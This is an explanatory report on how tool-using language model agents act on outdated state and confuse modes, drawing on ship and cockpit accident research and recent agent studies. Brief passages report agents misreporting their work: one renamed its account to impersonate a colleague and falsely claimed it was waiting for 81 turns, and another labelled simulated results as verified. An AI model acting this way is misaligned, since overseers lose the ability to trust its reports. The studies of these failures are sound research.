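# Mode confusion and outdated state beliefs in tool-using language model agents

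## What it means to act on an outdated or mistaken state

A language model agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The tools might search a folder, query a database, edit a file or send an email. Such agents are prone to acting on facts about their surroundings that have changed since they read them, or acting as if a system were in one setting, such as a test setting, when it is in another. People make both mistakes too. Psychologists and engineers have studied them in ship and aircraft crews and power plant staff for over forty years, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

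### Text in, text out

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces text. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) represents it as a function from one non-empty string to another. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, enforces permissions and selects the text the model sees. At each step, the harness gives the model a context, which is text containing the task, any instructions and the results of earlier tool calls. If the model's reply contains a tool call (the name of a tool and the arguments to run it with), the harness runs the tool and adds the call and its output, the tool result, to the context. The model then receives the longer context, and the loop repeats.

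In the same notation, running a tool is a function of the tool's current state, its name and its arguments:

$$T_R : T_S \times \mathcal{P} \times \mathit{Arg} \to \Sigma^+ \times T_S$$

A tool call produces an output string and a new tool state. Only the string goes into the model's context. The state stays outside, where other people and programs can keep changing it. The model therefore has only text readings of its environment. Each reading is correct at best for the moment when the tool ran, and it often has no timestamp.

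Environment state is what is true, at a given moment, of the files, databases, accounts and web pages the agent acts on. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) model the agent's relation to it as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard tool of decision theory. The agent cannot directly observe the true state at step *t*, *s*ₜ, so it collects partial observations and keeps a belief state, *b*ₜ. It plans from *b*ₜ and the user's goal, but the environment responds according to *s*ₜ, so a sensible plan can do damage when *b*ₜ differs from *s*ₜ. In this formulation the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's own action, so anything a colleague does in the meantime has to be treated as random, like network delays and system errors.

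Here, "belief" means the version of a fact that the agent's next action depends on, without implying anything about what goes on inside the model.

### One setting, one colleague

Suppose a company's billing system has a command, `send_invoices`, that writes messages to a staff-only log when the `delivery` setting is "sandbox" and emails them to customers when it is "live". A manager asks an agent to redesign the invoice and send 200 test copies. At 10:02 the agent reads the setting, gets back "delivery: sandbox", and starts work on the layout. At 10:15 someone in accounts switches the setting to "live" to prepare for the month's real invoices. At 10:24 the agent calls `send_invoices`, and 200 customers get a bill with made-up amounts.

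The agent acted on a stale belief, one that was true when the agent checked it but no longer true when the agent used it. The twenty-two minutes from 10:02 to 10:24 are the check-to-use gap. Security researchers call errors in this gap time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) errors. These are well known in operating systems, where an attacker might swap a file after a program checks it and before the program opens it. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) apply the idea to agents in *Mind the Gap*. They point out that an agent assumes the environment stays the same between one action and the next, and that an adversary or an external process can make this assumption false. Here the external process is the colleague in accounts, who need not have meant any harm.

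Many facts changed harmlessly between 10:02 and 10:24. This one mattered because it was a premise, a fact that must hold for a particular action to be correct. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines premises as the facts that must be true for an action to be executable, have the right parameters and be permitted. For `send_invoices`, the premises are a working mail server, the new template in place and, since the manager agreed only to a test, delivery set to sandbox. The paper is about memory that an agent carries from one session to the next, but the definition applies equally well within a single morning.

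The statement "Delivery was on sandbox at 10:02" is still true at 10:24, but an agent can go wrong if it drops the time and assumes delivery is still on sandbox. In *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, Bredereke and Lankenau (2004) make the related point that a user who knows they can't tell which of several things a machine will do has no reason to be surprised by any of them. They add that tracking several possibilities at once can quickly become more than a person can manage. An agent that doubted every line of its context would also get little done. The practical answer is re-verification, which means checking a premise again before relying on it. A re-verification policy sets which facts the agent checks again, when, and how much effort it spends on checking.

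### Modes and surprises

The delivery setting is also a mode, meaning a setting that changes what the same command does. For safety-critical systems, Bredereke and Lankenau count two states as different modes only if the system may behave differently from then on in a way that matters for safety. By that test, sandbox and live are different modes, but light and dark colour themes on the billing page are not.

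The call at 10:24 was therefore a mode error, an action that suits the mode the operator believes the system is in but not its actual mode. The mistaken belief behind a mode error is called mode confusion. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) gives the everyday example of a universal remote control. Someone watching a film on video gets a phone call and presses "mute", but nothing happens because the remote is still in VCR mode, where television commands don't work. Nothing on the remote shows which mode it is in, so the user has to remember which mode button was pressed last.

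*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes mode error as a breakdown between human and machine, in which the user loses track of the system's configuration and the system interprets the same input differently depending on that configuration. The company can therefore intervene on either side. It can help the agent keep track of the delivery setting, or it can replace `send_invoices` with separate commands for tests and real bills, so that there is no mode to track.

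A mode can also change without a direct command from the operator. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call this an indirect mode change when cockpit systems change their own status and behaviour based on their internal logic, sensor readings, and interpretation of the pilot's inputs. A change of this kind preceded the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* in 1995. Andre and Degani describe a smaller example in a car. The driver set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour, overrode it with the pedal to go faster, forgot about it, and eased off on an exit ramp. When the car slowed to 40, the cruise control took over again and the car jolted forward into the turn.

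The billing system might likewise go live by itself as soon as someone marks a template as approved. If the agent approves its new template as the last step of the redesign, it changes the mode itself, through a command that appears to have nothing to do with delivery. A colleague switching the mode is a simpler case, but the agent's position is much the same, because the mode changed without the agent ordering it.

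An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect. Rushby, Crow and Palmer (1999), in *An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions*, trace it to a mismatch between the system's behaviour and the operator's mental model, the picture of the system that guides what the operator does. The surprise often comes well after the mismatch. Bredereke and Lankenau describe a toy machine and a user whose mental model of it lacks one mode. The machine and the model diverge at the second input, but the outputs match the user's expectations until the fourth. In the billing example, belief and fact diverge at 10:15, the error follows at 10:24, and the surprise comes only when the first puzzled customer writes in.

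### Four errors that look alike

The customers have a wrong bill whatever the cause, but at least four different errors could have caused it, and a fix for one may not prevent another.

The agent might never have checked the setting. Suppose delivery had been set to live all morning, but the agent, accustomed to test systems that start in sandbox, assumed this one did too. Norman (1980), in *Errors in Human Performance*, saw people at an office photocopier assume that the default settings applied without looking, and called this a default error. He listed it separately from the mode error, in which the user believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another. In this example, the agent never read the setting, so it had no earlier reading to go out of date, and a single check at any point that morning would have prevented the mistake.

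In the story as first told, the agent checked the setting, but the setting changed before the agent acted. Someone reading the log would see that the agent checked before acting, as careful operators do, so telling it to "check first" would not have helped. A second check just before sending would have helped, as would a send command that tests the setting itself.

An agent can also see a change and fail to use it. Suppose that at 10:20 the agent listed the whole billing configuration to find the company's logo, and the result included the line "delivery: live". Both readings are now in the context, and the agent acts on the older one. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieving updated evidence from acting on it. It tests several abilities that have to work together, including noticing that an earlier belief is out of date, applying the new state without being prompted,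 and resisting a request that assumes the old state, as when the manager writes, "we're in sandbox, so go ahead and send them." Bredereke and Lankenau describe the human version as "Heard, but not listened to." Reading the setting again might not help, because the agent could ignore the new result too.

Lastly, the mode may be hidden. Suppose the description of `send_invoices` doesn't mention delivery, no tool reads the setting, and the command returns "200 sent" in either mode. The agent can't check the mode and has no reason to suspect there is one. Better habits won't prevent the mistake, so someone has to change the tool.

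These errors can overlap. The original story involves both a stale belief and a mode error, because the outdated fact was about a mode. Published terms don't always follow these distinctions either. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites earlier work on "state drift", in which the context contains some fact and the agent relies on an outdated version of it. Repairing such a case still requires checking whether the newer version was also in the context. *STT-Arena* (2026) uses "stale-state execution" for cases where an agent keeps acting on an outdated picture of the world after a change, such as by retrying a blocked route. The first attempt may well rest on a stale belief. By the third, the context contains the earlier failures, and the error looks more like a failure to use available evidence.

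From here on, this report focuses mainly on stale beliefs, where the agent checked a fact that has since changed. This is the error an agent can make even with ordinary care, and it becomes more likely the longer the agent works between reading something and relying on it. The other three errors matter mostly because people mistake them for stale beliefs.

### The model in the operator's seat

Norman wrote in 1980 that people who run complex machines were becoming "more like management than like skilled manipulators of controls." An airline pilot gives the autopilot its targets and then has to work out from the cockpit indications what the autopilot is doing with them. The agent is in much the same position with the billing system, because it gives commands, gets back short indications and must infer the rest. Research on how operators lose track of automation, and what helps them keep track,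 is therefore a sensible place to start.

A person usually supervises the agent in turn. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, note that frameworks for agent autonomy place this person's role on a scale from operator to observer. For the manager who asked for test invoices, the agent is the automation, and it can surprise her as the billing system can surprise the agent. She may know less than the agent about the delivery setting. If she approved the send at 10:20, she was relying on a reading from 10:02 that she had not taken herself.

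The same paper cautions that older research on supervision studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while agents serve ordinary users who hand over open-ended tasks in plain language. It adds that the problem in the older research was often a display the operator could read again, whereas an agent may already have acted on someone's files or accounts. This somewhat understates the risk in aviation, where misreading a display can also cause irreversible harm, but the point about training seems right, since the manager has had no training on this billing system.

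The model also lacks the incidental cues a human operator gets, because it receives only what the harness puts in its context. A human clerk might overhear a colleague in accounts say that invoices are going out today, or notice a banner on the billing page change colour. The model will miss an alert on a screen that no tool reads.

A language model also has no sense of elapsed time. Two neighbouring lines in its context look the same whether they were written three seconds or three days apart, unless the context includes timestamps. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses "temporal blindness" to mean the failure to account for real time between messages when deciding whether to call a tool. This can lead an agent to rely too much on an old result or needlessly fetch a recent one again. *ChronoState* (2026) treats elapsed clock time as a variable separate from the order of the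 text.

In other respects the model is better placed than a person. Norman put the capacity of human short-term memory at five to ten items, and noted that other activities interfere with the rehearsal that keeps them there. An agent can recover the 10:02 tool result exactly, provided the harness has kept it in the context. But that result may since have become outdated, and it does not fade in a way that might prompt doubt.

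The builders of an agent can also redesign its senses, because these are its tools, which are software. In Bredereke and Lankenau's account, an operator's senses stand between events in the world and events in the mind, and a designer can do little about them beyond making signals easier to notice. If `send_invoices` returned "200 sent, delivery: live", the mode would no longer be hidden, although in this case the agent would learn it only after sending the invoices.

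Most usefully, the harness can force a check of the current state before an action runs. Wang, Wang and colleagues describe a gate between planning and execution that holds each action that would change something or have outside consequences, and determines whether to check its premises before letting it through. In the billing example, the harness could read the delivery setting when the call to `send_invoices` arrives, and refuse the call unless the value is sandbox. The model would not have to initiate the check or act on the result. The colleague in accounts could still change the setting in the short gap between the harness's check and the send.

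## How ship and aircraft crews lost track of their automation

On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, more than a day passed between the crew checking a mode and depending on it. The ship left St George's, Bermuda, for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people on board. At 22:25 the next evening it ran onto a shoal 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The accident injured nobody but cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) describes what the equipment showed and how the officers responded.

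### A change of mode that nobody ordered

The ship's autopilot, made by STN Atlas, steered it along a programmed track using positions from a Raytheon GPS receiver, and corrected for wind and current. The navigator tested the equipment before departure and found it in "perfect" condition. At about 12:30 he compared the GPS position with one from Loran-C, a separate system that uses radio stations on land, and the two agreed to within about a mile.

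At 12:52 the GPS antenna cable separated from the antenna. The signal came back briefly, then failed for good at 13:11. The ship's owner had configured the receiver to switch automatically to dead reckoning whenever it lost the satellites. Dead reckoning starts from the last known position and adds the distance and direction travelled since, here taken from the ship's speed log and gyrocompass. The resulting latitude and longitude look just like the satellite ones but don't account for sideways drift. The wind was blowing from the east-north-east at about 16 knots and pushing directly on the ship's tall superstructure. The NTSB estimated that such a wind could also create a current that would carry the ship 8 miles off course in a day.

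The officers held a stale belief about the ship's navigation mode. The ship was navigating by satellite when the navigator checked, but half an hour later it had stopped doing so.

The receiver signalled the change in four ways. It chirped like a wristwatch alarm for one second, but the receiver was in the chart room behind the main console, where the officer on watch would probably not have heard it. For the rest of the voyage, its screen showed "SOL" and "DR", meaning that it had no valid satellite solution and was using dead reckoning. These letters were much smaller than the normal status information. The receiver also switched a status flag in the data it sent to the autopilot from "valid" to "invalid", but STN Atlas had not programmed the autopilot to read the flag. Finally, it closed an electrical switch meant for an external alarm, but the installer had not connected an alarm to it.

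The autopilot did not read the flag because of a misunderstanding between two manufacturers. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to Raytheon explains that the industry's data standard had no code for a receiver in dead-reckoning mode. Raytheon therefore labelled all its positions as GPS and relied on the flag to mark the bad ones. STN Atlas assumed that anything labelled GPS came from satellites, and that a failed receiver would send blank fields or a frozen position. Blank fields would have made the autopilot switch to its own estimated position and highlight this on every navigation display, but the fields contained plausible numbers, so it never switched.

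A developer could easily build the same fault into an agent's harness. A tool might return a setting with a field marking the value as coming from an old cache, and the wrapper code might pass only the setting to the model.

### Why the checks agreed with the error

The officers checked the ship's position every hour by plotting it on a paper chart, as the master required. However, they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart showed the ship where the receiver's dead reckoning put it. When the master visited the bridge, he looked at the plotted positions and the map on the radar display. These matched because the radar map used the same receiver, and they would have matched however far the ship had drifted.

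The autopilot's own check failed for a similar reason. It continuously calculated a position by dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the receiver's position by more than 200 metres. This is a reasonable test when the receiver is using satellites. But once the receiver was also dead reckoning from the same compass and speed log, both devices were making the same calculation, so the alarm did not sound.

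The officers' past experience made the alarm's silence more convincing. They were used to spells of poor satellite reception, which they called "chopping". These made the radar map jump about and usually set off the loud alarm. The NTSB suggests that the crew had come to rely on that alarm instead of the letters on the receiver, a pattern that Wiener and Curry named "primary/backup inversion" in 1980. The letters also appeared during chopping, so the officers may have learned to ignore them.

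Loran-C could have exposed the error, since it showed the correct position when the ship grounded. The chief officer testified that he compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 on the second day and found them about a mile apart. But the ship was probably more than ten miles off its track by then, so a working Loran-C should have shown a far larger difference. The NTSB found no sign of a malfunction and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking. The second officer, who had the last watch, said he treated Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

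The depth alarm did not help either. The officers normally set it to sound at 3 metres of water under the keel, but investigators found it set to zero, the setting for harbour. At 3 metres, it might have given the officers as much as 40 minutes' warning.

There was also evidence outside the ship from early evening. At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying it by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west. He told the master that the ship had passed the entrance buoy, without mentioning that he had not seen it.

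After 20:00 the lookouts reported a yellow light, and then several high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the traffic lanes, and were not generally visible from there. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the next buoy, but he told the master that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that perhaps the radar had not picked up the buoy. Because he trusted the GPS, he discounted everything that conflicted with it. A few minutes after 22:10 the lookouts reported blue and white water dead ahead, and again he took no action.

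At about 22:20 the ship suddenly veered to one side and then the other. The second officer switched to manual steering at once. The master ran to the bridge, turned on a second radar at a longer range, and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered a hard turn, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could respond. The officers noticed the letters on the receiver only afterwards.

The NTSB faults the crew's watchkeeping, but Woods and Sarter caution that someone who knows how an accident ended can easily pick out the critical piece of information and wonder how anyone missed it. An automatic log at the back of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge recorded impossible courses, alternating between 197° and 000°, for almost the whole voyage. Investigators could use it to date the fault to the minute, but it would have looked like a routine printout to an officer with no reason to doubt the GPS.

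### "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?"

Norman's early work on mode error concerned simpler machines. In *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, Sarter and Woods (1993) summarise his recipe for producing more errors as making the same thing work differently in different modes. Research at the time dealt mostly with devices such as word processors, which people used at their own pace and which responded only to their commands.

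Sarter and Woods thought this account was too narrow for a modern cockpit. An airliner's flight management system, the set of computers that can fly a programmed route, also changes mode when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when its speed strays outside safe limits. A pilot can therefore make an error by failing to step in after the system changes mode. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* mostly made errors of this kind. They gave the autopilot no wrong command, but left it running after its source of positions had changed.

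On this view, the operator needs mode awareness, the ability to keep track of what the automation is doing and anticipate what it will do next. Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, add that a lack of it is "not simply a pilot problem". Earl Wiener, who had surveyed airline pilots in the 1980s, used to say that the most common questions in automated cockpits were what the system is doing, why it is doing that, and what it will do next. Sarter and Woods added the question of how the crew ever got into that mode. Answering it requires a history of inputs and events, which they proposed showing on displays.

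A 1990 crash at Bangalore illustrates how a crew can lose track of an aircraft's automation. The aircraft had a descent mode that put the engines at idle and ignored any altitude limits programmed earlier. Pilots could enter it in at least three ways, one of which was to select a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude already set. The pilot seems to have done this without expecting a change of mode, and the crew discovered the change about 10 seconds before impact.

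Accidents are rare, so Sarter and Woods also studied ordinary pilots, all of them flying or learning to fly the Boeing 737-300. They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds agreed that the automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% agreed that there were modes or features they did not understand. The pilots also described particular incidents, and 28 of these reports concerned mode changes that the pilot had not commanded, most often a switch out of the mode that holds a chosen rate of climb or descent. The system makes this switch when the chosen rate is pushing the aircraft's speed out of range, and the rate can then change sharply without any action by the crew.

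In one incident in the survey, the aircraft's computer held an outdated cruise altitude. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off at 29,000 feet instead of 31,000, and the crew never updated the computer. The aircraft did not start down at the point where it should have, and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before the pilots worked out why.

In the second study, Sarter watched ten crews train for the new aircraft in simulator sessions. The crews learned the basic procedures within about three sessions, but they continued to have trouble following mode changes and applying what they knew to unusual situations. A pilot might correctly describe what the automatic throttle does in a normal take-off, but be unable to use that knowledge when the take-off had to be abandoned.

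The third study tested this directly. Twenty pilots each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events and questions designed to reveal what they understood. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in automated cockpits, and six were just finishing training. Before take-off, the researchers asked each pilot how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots. At that speed the automatic throttle is still driving the engines towards take-off power, so a pilot who pulls the levers back must also disconnect it, or the levers will advance again. Sixteen of the 20 didn't mention disconnecting it. Only five expected both of the main mode indications that appear during the take-off run, and only five knew the altitude at which the go-around mode, used for breaking off a landing, becomes available.

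Later in the flight, the researchers cut off the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator vanished from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that removing a symbol may be a poor way to report a fault. A tool that drops a field from its output when the value is unavailable creates much the same problem for an agent.

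Five of the six trainees and two of the 14 experienced pilots at least once entered a new target and forgot to activate the mode that would act on it. The equivalent mistake in software is editing a configuration without applying it.

These results have limits. Only 15% of the pilots answered the questionnaire, and those who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply. Many of the simulator results come from asking pilots to predict or explain a mode, so they measure pilots' understanding more than mode changes missed in flight. The researchers did not time the glideslope delays precisely. Still, a survey, training observations and a planned experiment all pointed to the same weaknesses, which is better evidence than any one of them alone.

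### Noticing from what the aircraft does

According to Woods and Sarter, crews usually discover that they have the mode wrong from the aircraft's unexpected behavior rather than from the displays. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where it should begin to descend, or through an altitude where it should level off. By then there may be too little time to recover. The *Royal Majesty* fits this pattern closely. The letters on the receiver were visible for 33 hours without effect. The crew reacted immediately when the ship swerved suddenly, but it ran aground within five minutes.

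The phrase "most cases" deserves only moderate weight. Woods and Sarter give no counts, and much of their material came from asking pilots about surprises. A pilot who caught a wrong mode on the display early might not have felt surprised, and so would have had nothing to report. The glideslope result is less open to this objection because the researchers caused the fault themselves and watched for the response.

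If the pattern is even roughly right, many agents are less likely than a pilot to notice that they have misread the mode. The pilot is still in the aircraft and can feel it descend or see the ground. The billing agent never sees the invoices arrive, so a customer is surprised instead. An agent that changes a setting for tonight's scheduled job may have finished its run before the job starts.

Other tasks give the agent more feedback. A coding agent can run the program it has just edited, and a failed test can reveal a mistake much as a missed altitude does for a pilot. Whether the agent can catch a mistake in time depends on whether a tool returns the action's effect to the context before the agent does further harm. If no tool does, the agent has to check before it acts. This is an inference from pilots to agents, which the cockpit studies did not test.

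### Lessons to test on agents

The *Royal Majesty* accident suggests that a system should announce a change of mode that its operator did not request. The NTSB judged that a connected external alarm, or an internal one that someone had to silence, would have alerted the officers soon after they left Bermuda. That judgement is plausible but concerns only one accident. The pilots' 28 reports show that unrequested changes cause trouble elsewhere too, so the evidence for the problem is fairly good. The evidence that announcements solve it is weaker, since chopping may have taught this crew to ignore a warning. Experiments with sound and touch signals, described later, bear on that question. A simple test for agents would be to change the delivery setting midway through a set of runs, insert a notice in half of them, and count the wrong sends.

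A reading should also come with its source and validity. The case for this is strong when software uses the reading. The receiver sent the right flag and the autopilot had a suitable response to lost data, but the accident happened partly because the flag did not trigger that response. A harness can check such a flag on every call, whereas STN Atlas's own manual warned that human navigators can lose interest. The case is weaker for people, because the receiver did show its source and validity on the same 3-by-3.5-inch screen from which the officers copied the coordinates each hour. The NTSB blamed the size of the letters, the receiver's location and the crew's familiarity with the message, but it did not compare different displays. Studies of where pilots look provide some of the missing evidence. An agent will at least have the whole tool result in its context, but whether it acts on a line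 reading "source: cache, not verified" needs testing.

The accident best supports checking against an independent source. Every check that relied on the receiver, or on the same compass and speed log, agreed with the wrong position. Loran-C had the right position, and the longer-range radar showed the island as soon as the master switched it on. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the International Chamber of Shipping, a shipowners' association, asks for bridge systems that compare several independent receivers and alert the crew to large differences. It says only that this "may" have prevented the accident, which seems fair. Loran-C and GPS could differ by up to a mile near Bermuda even when both were working, so an alarm with too low a threshold would have sounded constantly. The second officer also had independent evidence from his lookouts and explained it away, so a disagreement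 should stop the action until someone resolves it.

To test this on an agent, a builder could plant a wrong delivery setting in the cache that the agent normally reads. A second check would read the same cache in some runs and, in others, query the mail server to find where its outgoing messages are going. The cache check should catch none of the planted errors, just as the hourly plots caught none of the ship's drift.

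## Tracing how an agent's belief went out of date

An agent's log is fuller than the one from the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge, since it records every tool call and result in order. After a wrong action, someone can read the log to find out which of the agent's beliefs was wrong and when it became wrong, and choose the repair based on that.

The agent's log contains the agent's readings of its environment, so it may not show a change made by someone else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and access, and tool information as the material investigators are likely to need. To trace an outdated belief, investigators also need the exact context the model received at each step, because the harness may have shortened it. They also need the environment's own history of changes, such as a database audit log or a file's version history.

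### From the wrong action back to the change

1. Write down the wrong action exactly: the tool, its arguments and the time it ran.
2. List the action's premises.
3. For each premise, find the last observation before the action. Note its time and value, and whether it came from a tool result, a summary or the user.
4. Look for the moment when the fact actually changed, and for who or what changed it. This usually means searching records outside the agent's log.
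5. Search everything that entered the context between the change and the action for a cue, meaning any text from which the agent could have worked out that the fact had changed.
6. Name the point where the belief and the environment parted, which is the first moment when the value the agent relied on was no longer true.

For the test invoices that went to real customers, the result looks like this:

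| Premise of `send_invoices` at 10:24 | Last observation | Actual change | Cue in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail server works | None | None | None |
| The new template is in place | 10:20, when the agent saved it | None | None |
| Delivery is set to sandbox | 10:02, "delivery: sandbox" | 10:15, by a colleague in accounts | None |

The agent's belief stopped matching the environment at 10:15. The agent also never checked the mail server, but its assumption about the server happened to be correct, so that omission doesn't explain the mismatch. In the variant where the agent saw "delivery: live" at 10:20, the last row would contain a cue. The mismatch would still begin at 10:15, but the repair would be different.

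*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar record to analyse 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Each entry is tied to a place in the log so that a reader can check it. The paper's labels for how an agent handled contradicting evidence are useful in step 5: the agent used it, acknowledged it without acting on it, had it in context but never mentioned it, or never received it.

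If step 3 turns up no observation, the belief did not go out of date, because the agent never checked. The same paper describes an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The log contained no evidence that Alex had received the question.

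The best way to trace an outdated belief is to read backwards from the visible failure and keep going past the first mistake that looks decisive. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs of coding agents. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point beyond recovery, and about 16 for the first outward sign of trouble. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted these labels and two people checked every one. Wang, Wen and colleagues traced where the error began in 88 runs and compared that with the step human annotators had marked as decisive. In 37 of the runs the error began earlier, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption.

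If an agent doesn't mention a conflict, that is only weak evidence that it didn't encounter one. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents whose memory contradicted their written procedures, and the agents reported the contradiction in about one run in twenty. When an agent responded with a tool call, it almost never had a text field in which to report anything. The person tracing the error therefore has to look for signs of a conflict in the tool results rather than in the agent's remarks.

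A replay can test the diagnosis. *ReplayRCA* (2026) asks a reviewer to name one step and a replacement action. It then resets the environment to just before that step, runs the replacement, and lets the agent continue alone, repeating this several times to see how often the task succeeds. For an outdated belief, the obvious replacement is to check the suspect fact again. If the billing agent now reads "live" and stops, the old reading was the problem, but if it sends the invoices anyway, a fresh reading was not enough. This method requires an environment that can be restored, so it suits a test copy of the billing system better than the real one.

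### Changes from outside, and changes the agent made itself

The simplest cause is an outside change that nobody announced. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) gives the example of a web shop that offers free shipping on orders above a threshold. An agent reads the threshold as 100, someone lowers it to 50 in the configuration file, and the agent then tells a customer that an order of 60 does not qualify.

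The researchers built 40 tasks, each asking a question whose answer lay in a set of files. They planted a false fact in a file and restored the original as soon as the agent had read it. When the agents were not told of the change, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the answer that matched the restored files in 20 of the 40 tasks, GLM 5.2 in 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 24. All three models got all 40 right when the files never changed. Outdated readings may cause somewhat more errors than these results suggest, because the restored facts were real and a model could have known them from training.

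When this is the cause, the log shows that the agent read the file correctly and, some time later, took an action that fit what it had read. Only the file's history shows what happened to the file in between.

When the agent causes the change itself, the log contains it, but often under another name. In one of two coding examples from *StateTape* (2026), an agent reads a function called `parse_config`, which never raises an error, and several steps later edits it to reject files with missing keys. The old text stays in the context. *CORVUS* (2026) notes that such outdated text leads agents to refer to code or line numbers that no longer exist. Their edits then fail, which at least exposes the mistake.

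The second example is harder to spot. A function called `read_config` calls `load`, which is imported from a module for one file format. The agent changes the import line so that `load` comes from a module for a different format. The text of `read_config` is unchanged, so comparing the agent's old reading with the file would show no difference, but the function now behaves differently. Step 4 therefore has to cover whatever the premise depends on, as well as the item the agent read. The same applies if approving a template switches the billing system to live. The log would show "template approved", and the reader would have to know that the command also changes the billing mode.

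### Summaries that keep a fact and lose its date or source

A long run eventually outgrows the model's context. The harness then usually performs compaction: it pauses the agent and has a language model summarise the run so far. According to *Beyond Compaction* (2026), prose summaries erase the record of where each piece of information came from, and the agent needs that record to revisit its own reasoning.

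Losing a fact entirely may be safer than keeping it without a record of when it was true. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and asked Claude about 20 of them. Claude answered 40% correctly and said that it no longer had the other 60%. An agent that knows a fact is missing can look it up again, but an agent whose summary includes "delivery is sandbox", with no time attached, has no obvious reason to check.

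*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often stored memories lose the source of a claim. The researchers wrote pairs of histories containing the same claim. In one, the user stated it. In the other, it came only from a source that could not authorise acting on it, such as a third party's report. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then turned the histories into stored memories under seven different sets of instructions. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least some memories implied more authority than the source had. On average, the models kept 26.0% of the unauthorised claims, and about two thirds of those lost the distinction between the two kinds of source. Agents given memories without their sources took an action they should not have taken 50.3% of the time. In a test of the whole process, storing a source label with each memory cut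 the rate of such actions from 16.9% to zero, with almost no effect on legitimate tasks.

That study is about who said something, while Hu and Ramachandran (2026) varied the date in *The Memory Trust Gap*. They gave small Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, an old note and a current, authoritative entry that contradicted it. The 8-billion-parameter model never followed a plain old note. But dating the note later than the current entry raised the model's reliance on it by 56 percentage points on average, and a difference of one day was enough. Removing the label that marked the text as notes added about 32 points.

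A summary can accidentally make an old reading look newer than it is. If the harness writes a summary at 14:00 and lists "delivery: sandbox" under the heading "status at 14:00", a reading from 10:02 now looks newer than a tool result from 13:00. The study tested models only up to 8 billion parameters, so larger models may resist this better. Comparing each summary in a trace with the tool result it came from shows what was left out. The summary removes information that might have prompted the agent to check again, though the agent's belief rarely first becomes outdated at that point.

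### New evidence that the agent read but did not use

The last cause, agents failing to act on evidence they already have, is the hardest to fix with more checks. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued unchanged. In one case, an agent assigned to verify the results noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms concerned as verified.

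These figures need some care because the sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every run in which an agent noticed the evidence and recovered. It also covers errors of all kinds, not just outdated beliefs. Claude made the annotations, and the paper has no measure of how far people would agree with them. Three other studies give a clearer view because they set up the conflict deliberately.

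**Belief inertia.** Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, studied agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household that describes rooms in text. In a typical case, the agent sees a knife on the counter, reasons that it still has to find a knife, and goes off to search. The researchers collected 100 such cases from agents they had trained further, and probed what the model would say about the fact in question. They added a yes-or-no question to the log and compared the model's raw scores, $\ell$, for the two answers. They then subtracted the same difference for the question asked without the log, to remove any general leaning towards "yes":

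$$A = y\,\big[(\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{with log}} - (\ell_{\text{yes}}-\ell_{\text{no}})_{\text{question alone}}\big]$$

Here *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so a positive *A* means the probed belief is correct. *A* was close to zero before the action that produced the new observation. After the action, but before its result arrived, *A* was strongly negative, which means the agent had formed a firm and wrong expectation. The result raised *A* only slightly, leaving it negative.

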